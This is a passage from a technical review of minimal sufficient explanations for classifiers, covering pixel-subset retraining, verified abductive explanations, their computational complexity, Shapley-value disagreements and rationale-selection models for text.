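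Testing a subset on another network trained on the same data can help show whether the cue is in the data or specific to the first network. If the cue is in the data, the second network should often respond to it. On CIFAR-10, one ResNet18 classified its own pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 that had started from different random weights classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many alternative patterns a network could learn, but the result could also mean that the initial random weights shape a network's response to fragments. By contrast, when Feng and colleagues ran 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses through a second architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Some SNLI hypotheses are known to give away the label without the premise, so real shortcuts in the data are a more plausible explanation there.

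### Retraining on the reduced inputs

Carter and colleagues answered the objection mainly by training new networks on the 5% subsets alone, so that such inputs resemble their training data. The table shows percent accuracy on the matching subsets of the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
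| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| None (full images) | – | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |

New networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical signals that generalize to new images.

The rows suggest another explanation. Accuracy depends mostly on which network chose the pixels, and hardly at all on which one was trained on them. ResNet20 even did better on pixels chosen by ResNet18 (94.9%) than on complete images (92.5%). This would be expected if the new networks were recovering the prediction of the network that chose the pixels, since that prediction also guided the selection in the test images. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes how a retrained classifier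 can infer the class from the location of the masked pixels, without using the colours of the remaining ones. The random subsets don't have this leak, so their 50% to 54% accuracy is better evidence that a few scattered pixels carry information about the class.

The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. A new Inception v3 trained on 10% pixel subsets reached 71.4% accuracy with selected pixels and 64.5% with random ones, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images. When the right class only had to be among the top five guesses, accuracy was higher with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%). The original network scored under 1% on random pixels, so the retrained model had very different abilities. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on subsets may not rely on the same features as the original.

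*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes two attempts to repair the retraining test. One replaces the removed pixels with noisy interpolated values to hide the mask's shape. The other judges all explanations with a single network trained on randomly masked images. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the interpolation method is still affected by post-processing that uses no information about the model. Hase and colleagues object to the separate network because its scores may not reflect the model being explained.

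### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues prefer to change the model. During training they add a copy of each text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged, so that the model becomes familiar with fragments. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. They then used random search to find the best short extracts. A negative sufficiency score means that the extracts gave the model at least as much confidence as the full text. On SNLI, the average score was −1.5 points for ordinary models and 15.4 for the retrained ones, so much of the sufficiency found in ordinary models had come from unfamiliar inputs. On four other datasets, where the question or claim always remained in the input, the score changed by less than five points and stayed negative. The objection that fragments are unfamiliar therefore matters more for some tasks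 than for others.

Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain on reduced inputs. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and one question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Accuracy on normal questions did not fall, and people's F1 score when answering the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Carter and colleagues blanked a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. This also produced larger sufficient subsets and improved accuracy on corrupted images by five to six points.

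Hase and colleagues' remedy trains the model to answer even when it is given only a fragment of the input, while Feng and colleagues' remedy trains it to be uncertain. The size of the smallest sufficient subset therefore depends partly on a choice about how to train the model on incomplete inputs, and that choice may have little effect on how the model handles complete ones.

### Larger vision models

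Recent networks can also keep their predictions on tiny subsets of the input. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their tool, ReX, blanks combinations of image parts, subdivides the parts that preserve the class, and ranks pixels by how much they contribute. It then restores pixels in that order until the original class returns, regardless of confidence. The average subset ranged from 5% of the image, for large recent models such as ConvNext-V2 Huge and EVA Giant, to 25% for an older Inception model. Subsets from different model families overlapped little, with average scores of 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical.

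Kelly and colleagues note that a very small subset may indicate overfitting, or it may show that the model is robust to blanked images. The ConvNext and EVA models were also more accurate than the Inception models (88% to 89% versus 80% to 84%), which makes simple overfitting less likely.

The results from Kelly and colleagues also show how much the size of the "smallest" subset depends on the procedure. They found that Inception v3 needed 24% of the image just to keep the same class, whereas Carter and colleagues had found subsets of 9% that kept 90% confidence, although on images the network was already sure about. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found larger subsets for misclassified images, by 2.6% of the image. The different stopping rules may explain this, since Carter and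 colleagues required a fixed confidence and Kelly and colleagues required only the same class.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, avoid both pixels and the fixed baseline. They work with the neurons that supply a vision model's final layer, which they call concepts without requiring that people can name them. The final layer must be linear, and each activation z must lie between 0 and 1. For a set S of neurons held at their actual values, the smallest possible lead of the predicted class over a rival class k is

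lead(S, k) = δ + Σ (q in S) z_q·Δ_q + Σ (q not in S) min(0, Δ_q)

Here Δ_q is the difference between the two classes' weights on neuron q, and δ is the difference between their constants. The last sum assumes that every free neuron takes the value that reduces the lead most. If the lead is positive for every rival, S is sufficient. The algorithm starts with all the neurons in S and removes any that can be freed while every lead stays positive. When it can't remove any more, S is subset-minimal, because freeing more neurons can only reduce the leads.

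On a classifier for cats, dogs and birds with 512 such neurons, the sets kept an average of 69% to 85% of the neurons, compared with 2% to 25% of pixels in the fixed-baseline studies. The most careful removal order left an average of 354 neurons, a rule about fifty times faster left 372, and removing neurons in index order left 434. Besides using different units, the two approaches have different requirements. The guarantee covers every combination of activations in the permitted range, including combinations that no image would produce, and this probably forces the method to keep neurons it could otherwise drop. Unnatural inputs can therefore make a guaranteed set too long, whereas they can make a fixed-baseline subset too short.

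To show the result to people, Hoarau and colleagues project the selected neurons back onto the image as a heatmap, using Integrated Gradients or a similar method, DeepLIFT. The guarantee covers the neurons but not the highlighted pixels, so blanking the rest of the image could still change the prediction.

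## Provably minimal explanations from logic and verification

OPTIMUS-Prime's guarantee covers only the neurons that feed a linear final layer. Researchers in logic and software verification have sought the same guarantee for the input features of entire models, including neural networks. Their explanations come with a proof, but many are long.

Let f(x) now stand for the predicted class, and let Ω be the set of allowed inputs. A set S of features is sufficient for x if

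f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Ω that has the same values as x on S

Ω can be the whole input space, or only the inputs within a radius ε of x, which usually means that no feature changes by more than ε. A smaller Ω makes sufficiency easier, and if the prediction never changes within ε, even the empty set is sufficient. The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it.

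Adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, because fewer inputs remain to check. The algorithms below depend on this property, which may not hold when sufficiency is defined with a fixed baseline.

### From decision diagrams to neural networks

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, study classifiers that compute the probability of a class from yes-or-no features. They convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that checks the features in a fixed order and always reaches the same decision as the classifier. They then use the diagram to extract the subset-minimal sufficient sets, which they call prime-implicant explanations after the equivalent term in logic.

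One of their examples is a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and this decision has three minimal sets:

- experience and grades
- experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

Another classifier predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one member, whom it correctly labels a Republican, three yes votes are enough to keep the label if every other vote is set to a fixed baseline of no. If the other votes can take any value, the smallest sets that guarantee the label contain nine votes. Shih and colleagues proved that the two minimum sizes are equal for monotone classifiers, in which changing a feature from no to yes never turns a positive decision into a negative one.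 Unlike the admissions classifier, the voting classifier is not monotone, so its two sizes can differ.

Decision diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided them by translating a neural network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. A hidden neuron that outputs y = max(a, 0) becomes the equation a = y − s, where y and s cannot be negative and a yes-or-no variable forces one of them to be zero. The solver looks for an allowed input that matches x on S but that the network assigns to a different class. If it proves that none exists, S is sufficient. Otherwise it returns a counterexample. Ignatiev and colleagues called the resulting sets abductive explanations, because abduction means reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would imply it.

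They trained four small networks on the voting data and explained the same Republican's classification with only three to five votes. Fewer votes are enough to determine the classification in these networks than in the Bayesian classifier, where nine is already the minimum. The comparison therefore doesn't show that their method finds shorter explanations.

### Deleting one feature at a time

The standard algorithm needs one solver query per feature:

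1. Start with S containing every feature.
2. Take the next feature and ask the solver whether S is still sufficient without it.
3. If so, remove the feature for good. If not, keep it for good.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

The result is subset-minimal. The algorithm keeps a feature only if S would be insufficient without it, and S can only shrink afterwards. Removing that feature from the final set would therefore leave a subset of an insufficient set, which must also be insufficient.

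The order in which features are tested can change the explanation. In the AND/OR model, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (1,1,1), testing feature 3 first gives {1,2}, and testing feature 2 first gives {1,3}. In x1 OR (x2 AND x3), the order also affects the size: testing feature 1 first gives {2,3}, and testing it last gives the cardinality-minimal {1}. A good order therefore tests the most important features last, but choosing one requires some idea of which features are important before the explanation is computed.

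Ignatiev and colleagues also gave an algorithm for finding a cardinality-minimal set. Every counterexample differs from x on some group of features, and a sufficient set must contain at least one of them to rule out that counterexample. The algorithm proposes a smallest set that includes a feature from every group found so far. If the solver returns a new counterexample, the algorithm adds its group and tries again. The first proposed set with no counterexample is as small as possible, because every sufficient set must include a feature from each of these groups. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

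Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On the nine datasets where both searches finished within the time limit, subset-minimal sets contained an average of 58% of the features and cardinality-minimal sets 53%. Finding the smallest set took about two to fifty times as long per explanation. They doubted that the small reduction in length was worth the extra time.

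They also explained networks that distinguish two handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images. A subset-minimal explanation took an average of 53 seconds to compute and kept 64% of the 784 pixels. No search for a cardinality-minimal set finished within an hour. When the algorithm tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted of the bottom part of the image, because the pixels tested first were the easiest to remove. Testing the pixels furthest from the centre first gave a different set, as did testing dark pixels first. All of these sets are correct, but Ignatiev and colleagues conceded that the first might not satisfy some users, because it gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose the digit.

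### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how hard it is to decide whether a prediction has a sufficient set of at most k features. For a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, this can be decided in polynomial time. For decision diagrams the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed answer is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. The problem is also NP-hard for decision trees, as *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) notes, although people often regard trees as easy to interpret.

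For neural networks, the problem is complete for a class called Σ2P, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. It involves two nested searches, one for a set S and one through every way of filling in the other features to confirm that the predicted class stays the same. Even checking a single S is coNP-complete for a network. One counterexample is enough to reject S, but accepting it may require ruling out exponentially many inputs. Finding the fewest features to change to flip the prediction is NP-complete for networks and polynomial for perceptrons and decision diagrams. These results describe the worst case, and a solver may handle a particular network quickly.

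An obvious compromise is to accept a set that nearly always keeps the prediction. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, require only that

P(f(y) = f(x), given that y has the same values as x on S) ≥ δ

where the remaining yes-or-no features of y are random, each with probability 1/2. In the AND/OR model, fixing feature 1 alone keeps the output at 1 in three of the four remaining cases. With δ = 0.75, the explanation therefore shrinks from two features to one, but it no longer shows that feature 2 or feature 3 must also be on. The probability also depends on how the other features vary, and real features are rarely independent coin flips.

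The relaxation also removes the guarantee that adding features preserves sufficiency. Suppose the input to the AND/OR model is (1,1,0), so the output is still 1. Fixing feature 1 keeps the output with probability 0.75. Fixing feature 3 as well, at its actual value of 0, lowers the probability to 0.5. The deletion algorithm's proof of subset-minimality relies on that guarantee, so it no longer applies.

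The relaxation also does not make the problem easier in theory, because checking a set now means counting inputs instead of looking for one counterexample. In practice, random sampling can estimate the probability, but choosing the set remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for d features and any α above 0. Such a guarantee would therefore be little better than that of returning every feature, which is always within a factor d. The result holds even if the algorithm is allowed to misjudge sets whose probability falls slightly short of δ.

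### Faster proofs for image classifiers

Recent methods for neural networks mostly settle for subset-minimal sets and a small radius ε. VeriX orders the features by how sensitive the prediction is to each one, then deletes those it can. Its successor VeriX+ tests batches of neighbouring features, halving any batch it can't remove whole. This gives the same result as deleting features one at a time, with fewer queries. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) describe VeriX+ as the best earlier compromise between explanation size and computing time, but note that it relies on an exact solver that doesn't scale to large networks and that its results depend on the order of the features.

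Features that are individually removable may not be removable together. In the AND/OR model, either feature 2 or feature 3 can vary freely, but the prediction can change if both do. FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations) therefore adds up their possible effects. It replaces the network with linear upper bounds on how far each rival class k could get ahead of the predicted class. All the features in a set A can vary together if, for every k,

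b_k + Σ (j in A) c_kj ≤ 0

Here b_k is the bound on the rival's lead at x, which is negative when the predicted class is safely ahead, and c_kj is the most that varying feature j could add to it. FAME adds features to A greedily, choosing those that use up the least of the available margin. The bounds are loose when many features vary, so FAME first computes them for a few changes at a time, removes a batch from the explanation and then recomputes them. The final set is sufficient for the real network, but an exact solver might shrink it further.

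The table shows the average number of features and the time per explanation for networks trained on MNIST and on photographs of traffic signs. FAME alone uses only the linear bounds. The last column gives results for FAME plus a run of VeriX+, which guarantees subset-minimality.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
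| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but its sets were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network. Its speed advantage is clearer, especially without the final run of VeriX+. The networks were small, and the fully connected ones had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

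In a larger test, on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels per image), exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated batches freed an average of 476 pixels in about 32 minutes, leaving 548 in the explanation. The complete procedure freed a reported average of only 241 pixels across the full dataset, leaving 783. The fixed-baseline searches of Carter and colleagues needed about 22 to 26 pixels on other CIFAR-10 networks. FAME's sets are far larger even though each colour value could change by only 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Boumazouza and colleagues mainly blame loose bounds for the gap between these sets and truly minimal ones, but, as with OPTIMUS-Prime, guaranteeing the prediction against every allowed combination of changes probably enlarges the explanation too. A pixel can belong to the set because changing it could help to flip the prediction, even if it is not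 evidence for the class.

Boumazouza and colleagues argue that once a proof guarantees sufficiency, size is the only remaining basis for comparing explanations. This ignores comprehensiveness. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Setting all the features in either set to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other set is enough to keep it there. Both sets therefore have the worst possible comprehensiveness score.

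### Models that make the search easier

The search is much easier when the model adds up separate effects. In a neural additive model, a small network f_i processes each feature alone, and the model adds the results:

score(x) = β + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n)

A positive decision requires a score of at least 0. For each feature i, Δ_i is the most its term can fall when the feature varies within the allowed range. A set is sufficient exactly when the Δ values of the features outside it add up to no more than the current score. Freeing the features with the smallest Δ first, while this condition holds, gives a smallest sufficient set.

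The rule x1 OR (x2 AND x3) fits this form, with a score of 2x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5. At (1,1,1) the score is 2.5, and freeing features 1, 2 and 3 can lower it by 2, 1 and 1 respectively. Freeing features 2 and 3 lowers the score by at most 2, so it stays positive, which leaves {1}. If feature 1 is freed first, the score can fall to 0.5, so neither of the others can be freed, which leaves {2,3}.

With neural components, computing every Δ exactly is usually infeasible. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to narrow an interval around each Δ until the intervals no longer overlap, which is enough to sort the features. Each query involves only one small component, and queries on different components can run in parallel. A binary search through the sorted list then finds the cardinality-minimal set, and the number of queries to the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The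 deletion algorithm needs one full-model query per feature and guarantees only a subset-minimal set.

The table compares the two approaches on one medical and two credit datasets, again by average number of features and time per explanation.

| Dataset | Smallest sets | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
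| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

On the Breast Cancer dataset, the subset-minimal sets were four times as large as necessary, a much bigger gap than in the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues. On Credit, a good feature order almost eliminated the gap. The new algorithm was slower than deletion on FICO HELOC, because sorting the features also takes time.

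Bassan and colleagues then replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds and produced even shorter explanations, averaging 2.7 features on Credit and 3.0 on FICO HELOC. But the verifier confirmed that only 31% of the Credit explanations and 25% of the FICO HELOC explanations were sufficient. The samples had missed some of the values at which a component falls furthest, so the explanations were shorter partly because the check was incomplete.

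Additive models cannot represent interactions between features in the score. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) adds components that depend on several features at once. It proves that finding a cardinality-minimal set then becomes Σ2P-hard again, even when each component depends on at most a fixed number of features. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of verifier queries is therefore not enough in the worst case.

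They found two ways around this. One is to use a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets a free feature take different values in different components. Suppose feature 2 appears in two components, which contribute −2 and 3 when it is off, and 3 and −2 when it is on. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can vary. Under the stricter definition, both components can contribute −2 at once, giving −4, so the feature must stay in the explanation. The stricter test is easier to compute because it treats each component separately. Any set that passes it is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but may be larger than necessary. On nine datasets with pairwise interactions and ε = 0.1, this method was the fastest on eight but gave the smallest average explanation on only four.

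The other way is to restrict which features interact. If the interactions divide the features into small separate groups, the algorithm can treat each group as a single component and find a cardinality-minimal set for the original model. Its sets were the smallest on all nine datasets, as guaranteed, and it was the fastest on seven. On FICO HELOC, its average explanation contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two versions of deletion. The method becomes harder to run as the groups grow. On a bike-sharing dataset, Refaeli and colleagues raised test accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930 by allowing interactions among four features instead of two, but this made the search much harder to complete.

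### Many minimal sets for one prediction

Several explanations of the same classification can each be provably minimal, meaning that nothing can be dropped from them. Shih and colleagues found 30 minimal sets of votes for the classification of the Republican in their example. Two of these sets tie for shortest, with nine votes each, and they share eight of those votes.

Ignatiev and colleagues suggest listing several explanations or letting users specify which features they prefer. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* aims to recover the complete list, and illustrates why with a server that fails if its power supply fails, if both mirrored disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. An engineer who wants to prevent another failure needs to know all of these combinations, not just the shortest. On logical formulas with 14 variables and about 18 minimal sets each, the paper reports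 finding 67% of the sets, compared with 24% for the best competing learning methods. The method therefore still misses some sets, and a user who received all 18 would no longer have a short explanation.

A shorter summary reports only the features that all the minimal sets share. Finding them takes one query per feature, which checks whether fixing all the other features guarantees the prediction. If it doesn't, the feature belongs to every sufficient set. This method identifies feature 1 in the AND/OR model but no features in the admissions example, because each of the four features there appears in only two of the three minimal sets.

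The alternative is to report every feature that appears in at least one minimal set. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) calls such features relevant. Deciding whether a feature is relevant takes polynomial time for decision trees, but for neural networks the paper shows only that the problem is in Σ2P. The list of relevant features can also be long, and for the admissions decision it includes all four.

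### Disagreements with Shapley values

A feature that appears in no minimal sufficient set is never needed to guarantee the prediction, yet its Shapley value can be large. Huang and Marques-Silva objected in 2023 that Shapley values can rank such a feature above one that does appear in a minimal sufficient set. For example, suppose a model with two binary features outputs 1 whenever x1 is on. When x1 is off, it outputs 0 if x2 is on and 4 if x2 is off. At (1,1) the output is 1, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1}.

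Suppose the Shapley calculation averages over unknown switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The average output is 1.5 when both are unknown, 0.5 when only x2 is known to be on, and 1 when x1 is known to be on, whether or not x2 is also known. Adding feature 1 first changes the average by −0.5, and adding it second changes it by +0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding feature 2 first changes the average by −1, and adding it second changes it by 0, so its Shapley value is −0.5. All of the attribution therefore goes to feature 2, even though feature 1 guarantees the output and feature 2 could vary freely.

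A defender of Shapley values can reply that the two methods serve different purposes. Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features, and learning that x2 is on does lower the expected output. Wäldchen and colleagues draw a similar distinction: Shapley values distribute the total among the features, whereas their method searches for a small group of features guaranteed to achieve a certain value. On this view, the mistake is to read a large Shapley value as evidence that the prediction depends on keeping that feature fixed. The reply is persuasive when the output is a quantity such as a price, but weaker when 0, 1 and 4 are only class labels, since their average then has no meaning.

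The disagreement also depends on what the Shapley formula measures. If a set of features is worth 1 when it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, a feature that appears in no minimal set always has a Shapley value of 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. The attributions are then (1, 0) for the two-switch model and the familiar (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the AND/OR model. For the admitted applicant, experience and grades get 1/3 each, and the other two features get 1/6 each. This combines the three minimal sets into one attribution vector, but every feature has a non-zero entry, and computing the vector requires checking many subsets for sufficiency.

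## Text rationales: how short a selection can be before accuracy falls

Methods that prove sufficiency leave a trained model unchanged and search for features that guarantee its answer. Text researchers often change the model instead, so that it first selects a few words and then predicts from those words alone. Shortening this selection, called the rationale, can reduce accuracy, though the loss is modest on several datasets. However, a selector and a predictor that are trained together can also keep accuracy high by developing a code, in which case a very short rationale supports accurate predictions without explaining them.

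### A selector, a predictor and two penalties

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks jointly. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. A draw from these probabilities produces a mask z, with z_t = 1 if word t stays. The predictor sees only the words that stay. Nobody marks the right words in the training data, and both networks learn by minimizing

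(prediction − true answer)² + λ₁·Σ z_t + λ₂·Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

The λ₁ term counts the selected words, and the λ₂ term counts the points where the selection starts or stops. For beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. A four-word phrase from the middle of a review then has a penalty of 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 8λ₁, while four scattered words have a penalty of 4λ₁ + 8λ₂ = 20λ₁. Because a choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, training samples several selections per text and makes those with lower loss more likely.

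The reviews averaged 145 words and had separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 of them, people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. When it kept 7%, the share from sentences about the right aspect was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Selecting about as many words by attention weight gave 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. These percentages measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since even a comma counts as correct if it is in a sentence about the right aspect.

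In a second test, the model searched a forum for questions similar to a given one. Retrieval precision was 53.0 with the full body of the question, 54.6 with 12% of the words and 55.6 with 33%. A short selection can therefore work better than the full text when the text contains a lot of irrelevant detail. But the gain disappeared in a later test with a different training setup. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) found that precision fell from 51.6 to 43.6 when the same kind of selector kept 20% of the words. They did not pretrain the model to predict question titles, because a title is already close to being a rationale.

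### Mutual information and a fixed number of features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used a selector to explain a model that already exists. Their method, L2X, picks k features, with k fixed by the user as in LIME. It aims to maximize the mutual information between the selected features x_S and the model's output Y, meaning the amount by which knowing x_S reduces uncertainty about Y. Computing this exactly would require the probability of each output given every possible subset. L2X therefore trains a helper network g alongside the selector, and both maximize

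average of log g(Y | x_S)

Up to a constant, this average is a lower bound on the true mutual information. Once trained, the selector explains a prediction in a single pass, while LIME has to run the model thousands of times.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain two classifiers of film reviews averaging 231 words. The convolutional network kept its prediction for over 90% of reviews when it saw only the ten words L2X had selected, and the recurrent network kept its prediction for about 85% when it saw only one selected sentence. Crowd workers who read the ten words agreed with the convolutional network on 84% of reviews, and those who read the sentence agreed with the recurrent network on 77%. Neither classifier had learned from L2X, so these results can't be explained by a code that the classifiers and L2X had learned to share. However, a review with all but ten words blanked is an out-of-distribution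 input.

The training objective is more vulnerable because, according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), it measures mutual information only if the helper's output equals the true probability of Y given the selected features. A helper trained with the selector can learn from the selector's choice of features as well as from the features themselves.

### Setting a target length

It is hard to choose λ₁ so that the rationale comes out at a particular length. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replaced the penalty with a target. An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps as little information as possible about the input while still predicting the answer. Here the bottleneck is a selection of sentences, and the objective becomes

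prediction loss + β·Σ KL(θ_j ‖ π)

where θ_j is the probability of keeping sentence j, π is the target share, and KL measures how far apart the two are:

KL(θ ‖ π) = θ·log(θ/π) + (1 − θ)·log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.2, the penalty is zero when θ is 0.2. It rises to 0.22 for a sentence that the selector always drops and to 1.61 for one that it always keeps. Keeping a sentence must therefore improve accuracy enough to offset the larger penalty. The selector also incurs a penalty for dropping every sentence, whereas a penalty on the word count is lowest when nothing remains.

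Paranjape and colleagues compared an information bottleneck with a penalty that applies only above the target length. On five tasks from the ERASER benchmark, the bottleneck kept the average length within two percentage points of the target. The penalty often kept too few sentences, such as 4% on one task with a 20% target and 11% on another with a 25% target.

### What shorter selections cost

The table gives F1 scores for models of similar size in the same experiments. The last column is for a model that Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested only on human-marked evidence.

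| Task | Target share of sentences | Full text | Selected sentences | Human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |

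Dropping most of the text lowered scores by 0.4 to 7 points. The small loss on BoolQ is less impressive than it looks, because the full-text model was weak there. For BoolQ and Evidence Inference, a keyword search had first reduced each long document to one passage, so the model kept 20% of that passage, not of the whole document. On Evidence Inference, only about half of these passages contained the marked evidence.

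The last column suggests that the difficulty is in finding the right sentences, since the human-marked evidence was short and gave better results than the full text on every task. Part of that advantage may come from annotators leaving out passages that point away from the known answer, which makes the answer easier to guess. Paranjape and colleagues' selector did poorly on texts with evidence on both sides. For example, it classified a negative review of a *Babe* sequel as positive after selecting sentences that praised the first film.

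Training the selector on human-marked evidence for a quarter of the training texts recovered most of the lost accuracy on FEVER (88.8) and MultiRC (66.4), but little of it on film reviews (85.4) or clinical trials (46.7).

Yu and colleagues varied the selection length on one task, classifying beer reviews as positive or negative about appearance. Accuracy was 87.6% with the full text. A selector and predictor like the ones Lei and colleagues proposed reached 83.9% with 20% of the words and 82.1% with 10%. With the same shares of words chosen at random, accuracy was 72.3% and 65.7%. Halving the selection from 20% to 10% lowered the selector and predictor's accuracy by 1.8 points, about half the 3.7-point drop from the full text to 20%.

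### What ERASER found

The benchmark's experiments applied the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores only to attribution vectors. DeYoung and colleagues considered models that select text and then predict from it to be faithful by construction, so they measured only how well those selections agreed with human-marked evidence. The results give reason to doubt that assumption. When trained without human-marked evidence, Lei and colleagues' selector chose none of the marked words on five of the seven datasets. On FEVER it still scored 0.718, compared with 0.719 for a version trained on the human evidence. Accuracy therefore gives little indication of whether a rationale contains recognizable reasons.

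DeYoung and colleagues compared token rankings from LIME, gradients, attention and a random baseline, averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores over five selection lengths from 1% to 50% of tokens. LIME had the best scores on both measures on six of the seven datasets.

| Dataset (average tokens) | Comprehensiveness: LIME / random | Sufficiency: LIME / random |
|---|---|---|
| Movies (774) | 0.187 / 0.058 | 0.093 / 0.330 |
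| FEVER (327) | 0.212 / 0.034 | 0.014 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC (303) | 0.213 / 0.029 | −0.079 / 0.081 |
| e-SNLI (16) | 0.437 / 0.081 | 0.389 / 0.487 |

Attention agreed best with the human-marked evidence on five datasets, but its faithfulness scores were often poor. On FEVER they were almost identical to those of a random ranking (0.037 for comprehensiveness and 0.122 for sufficiency).

Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of length, but it hides how many tokens an explanation needs. Suppose that removing the top-ranked tokens lowers the model's confidence by 0.4 at all five lengths. Another ranking might lower it by 0, 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Both average 0.4, but the first ranking reaches its full effect when 1% of the text is removed, while the second still has no effect at 5%. The number of tokens in a given percentage also varies by dataset. One percent is about eight tokens in a film review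 but less than one in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with marked evidence.

### How a selection can give away the answer

Faithfulness by construction holds only for the predictor, which never receives the omitted words. It doesn't extend to the whole model, because the selector reads the full text and its choice can depend on any word. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a selector that keeps only the first word of a text when the answer is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The predictor can then infer the answer from the word's position alone.

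The same thing can happen with the three-switch model from the first section, x1 AND (x2 OR x3). Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and the selector may show one switch. An honest selector would always show switch 1. One that encodes the output in its choice can show switch 2 whenever the output is 1 and switch 3 whenever it is 0. The table also includes an outside evaluator, which is given how often each switch value occurs with each output but not how the selector chooses.

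| What the selector shows | Accuracy of a predictor trained with it | Average probability the evaluator gives the right output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 0.53 |
| Always switch 1 | 87.5% | 0.81 |
| Switch 2 if the output is 1, switch 3 if it is 0 | 100% | 0.56 |

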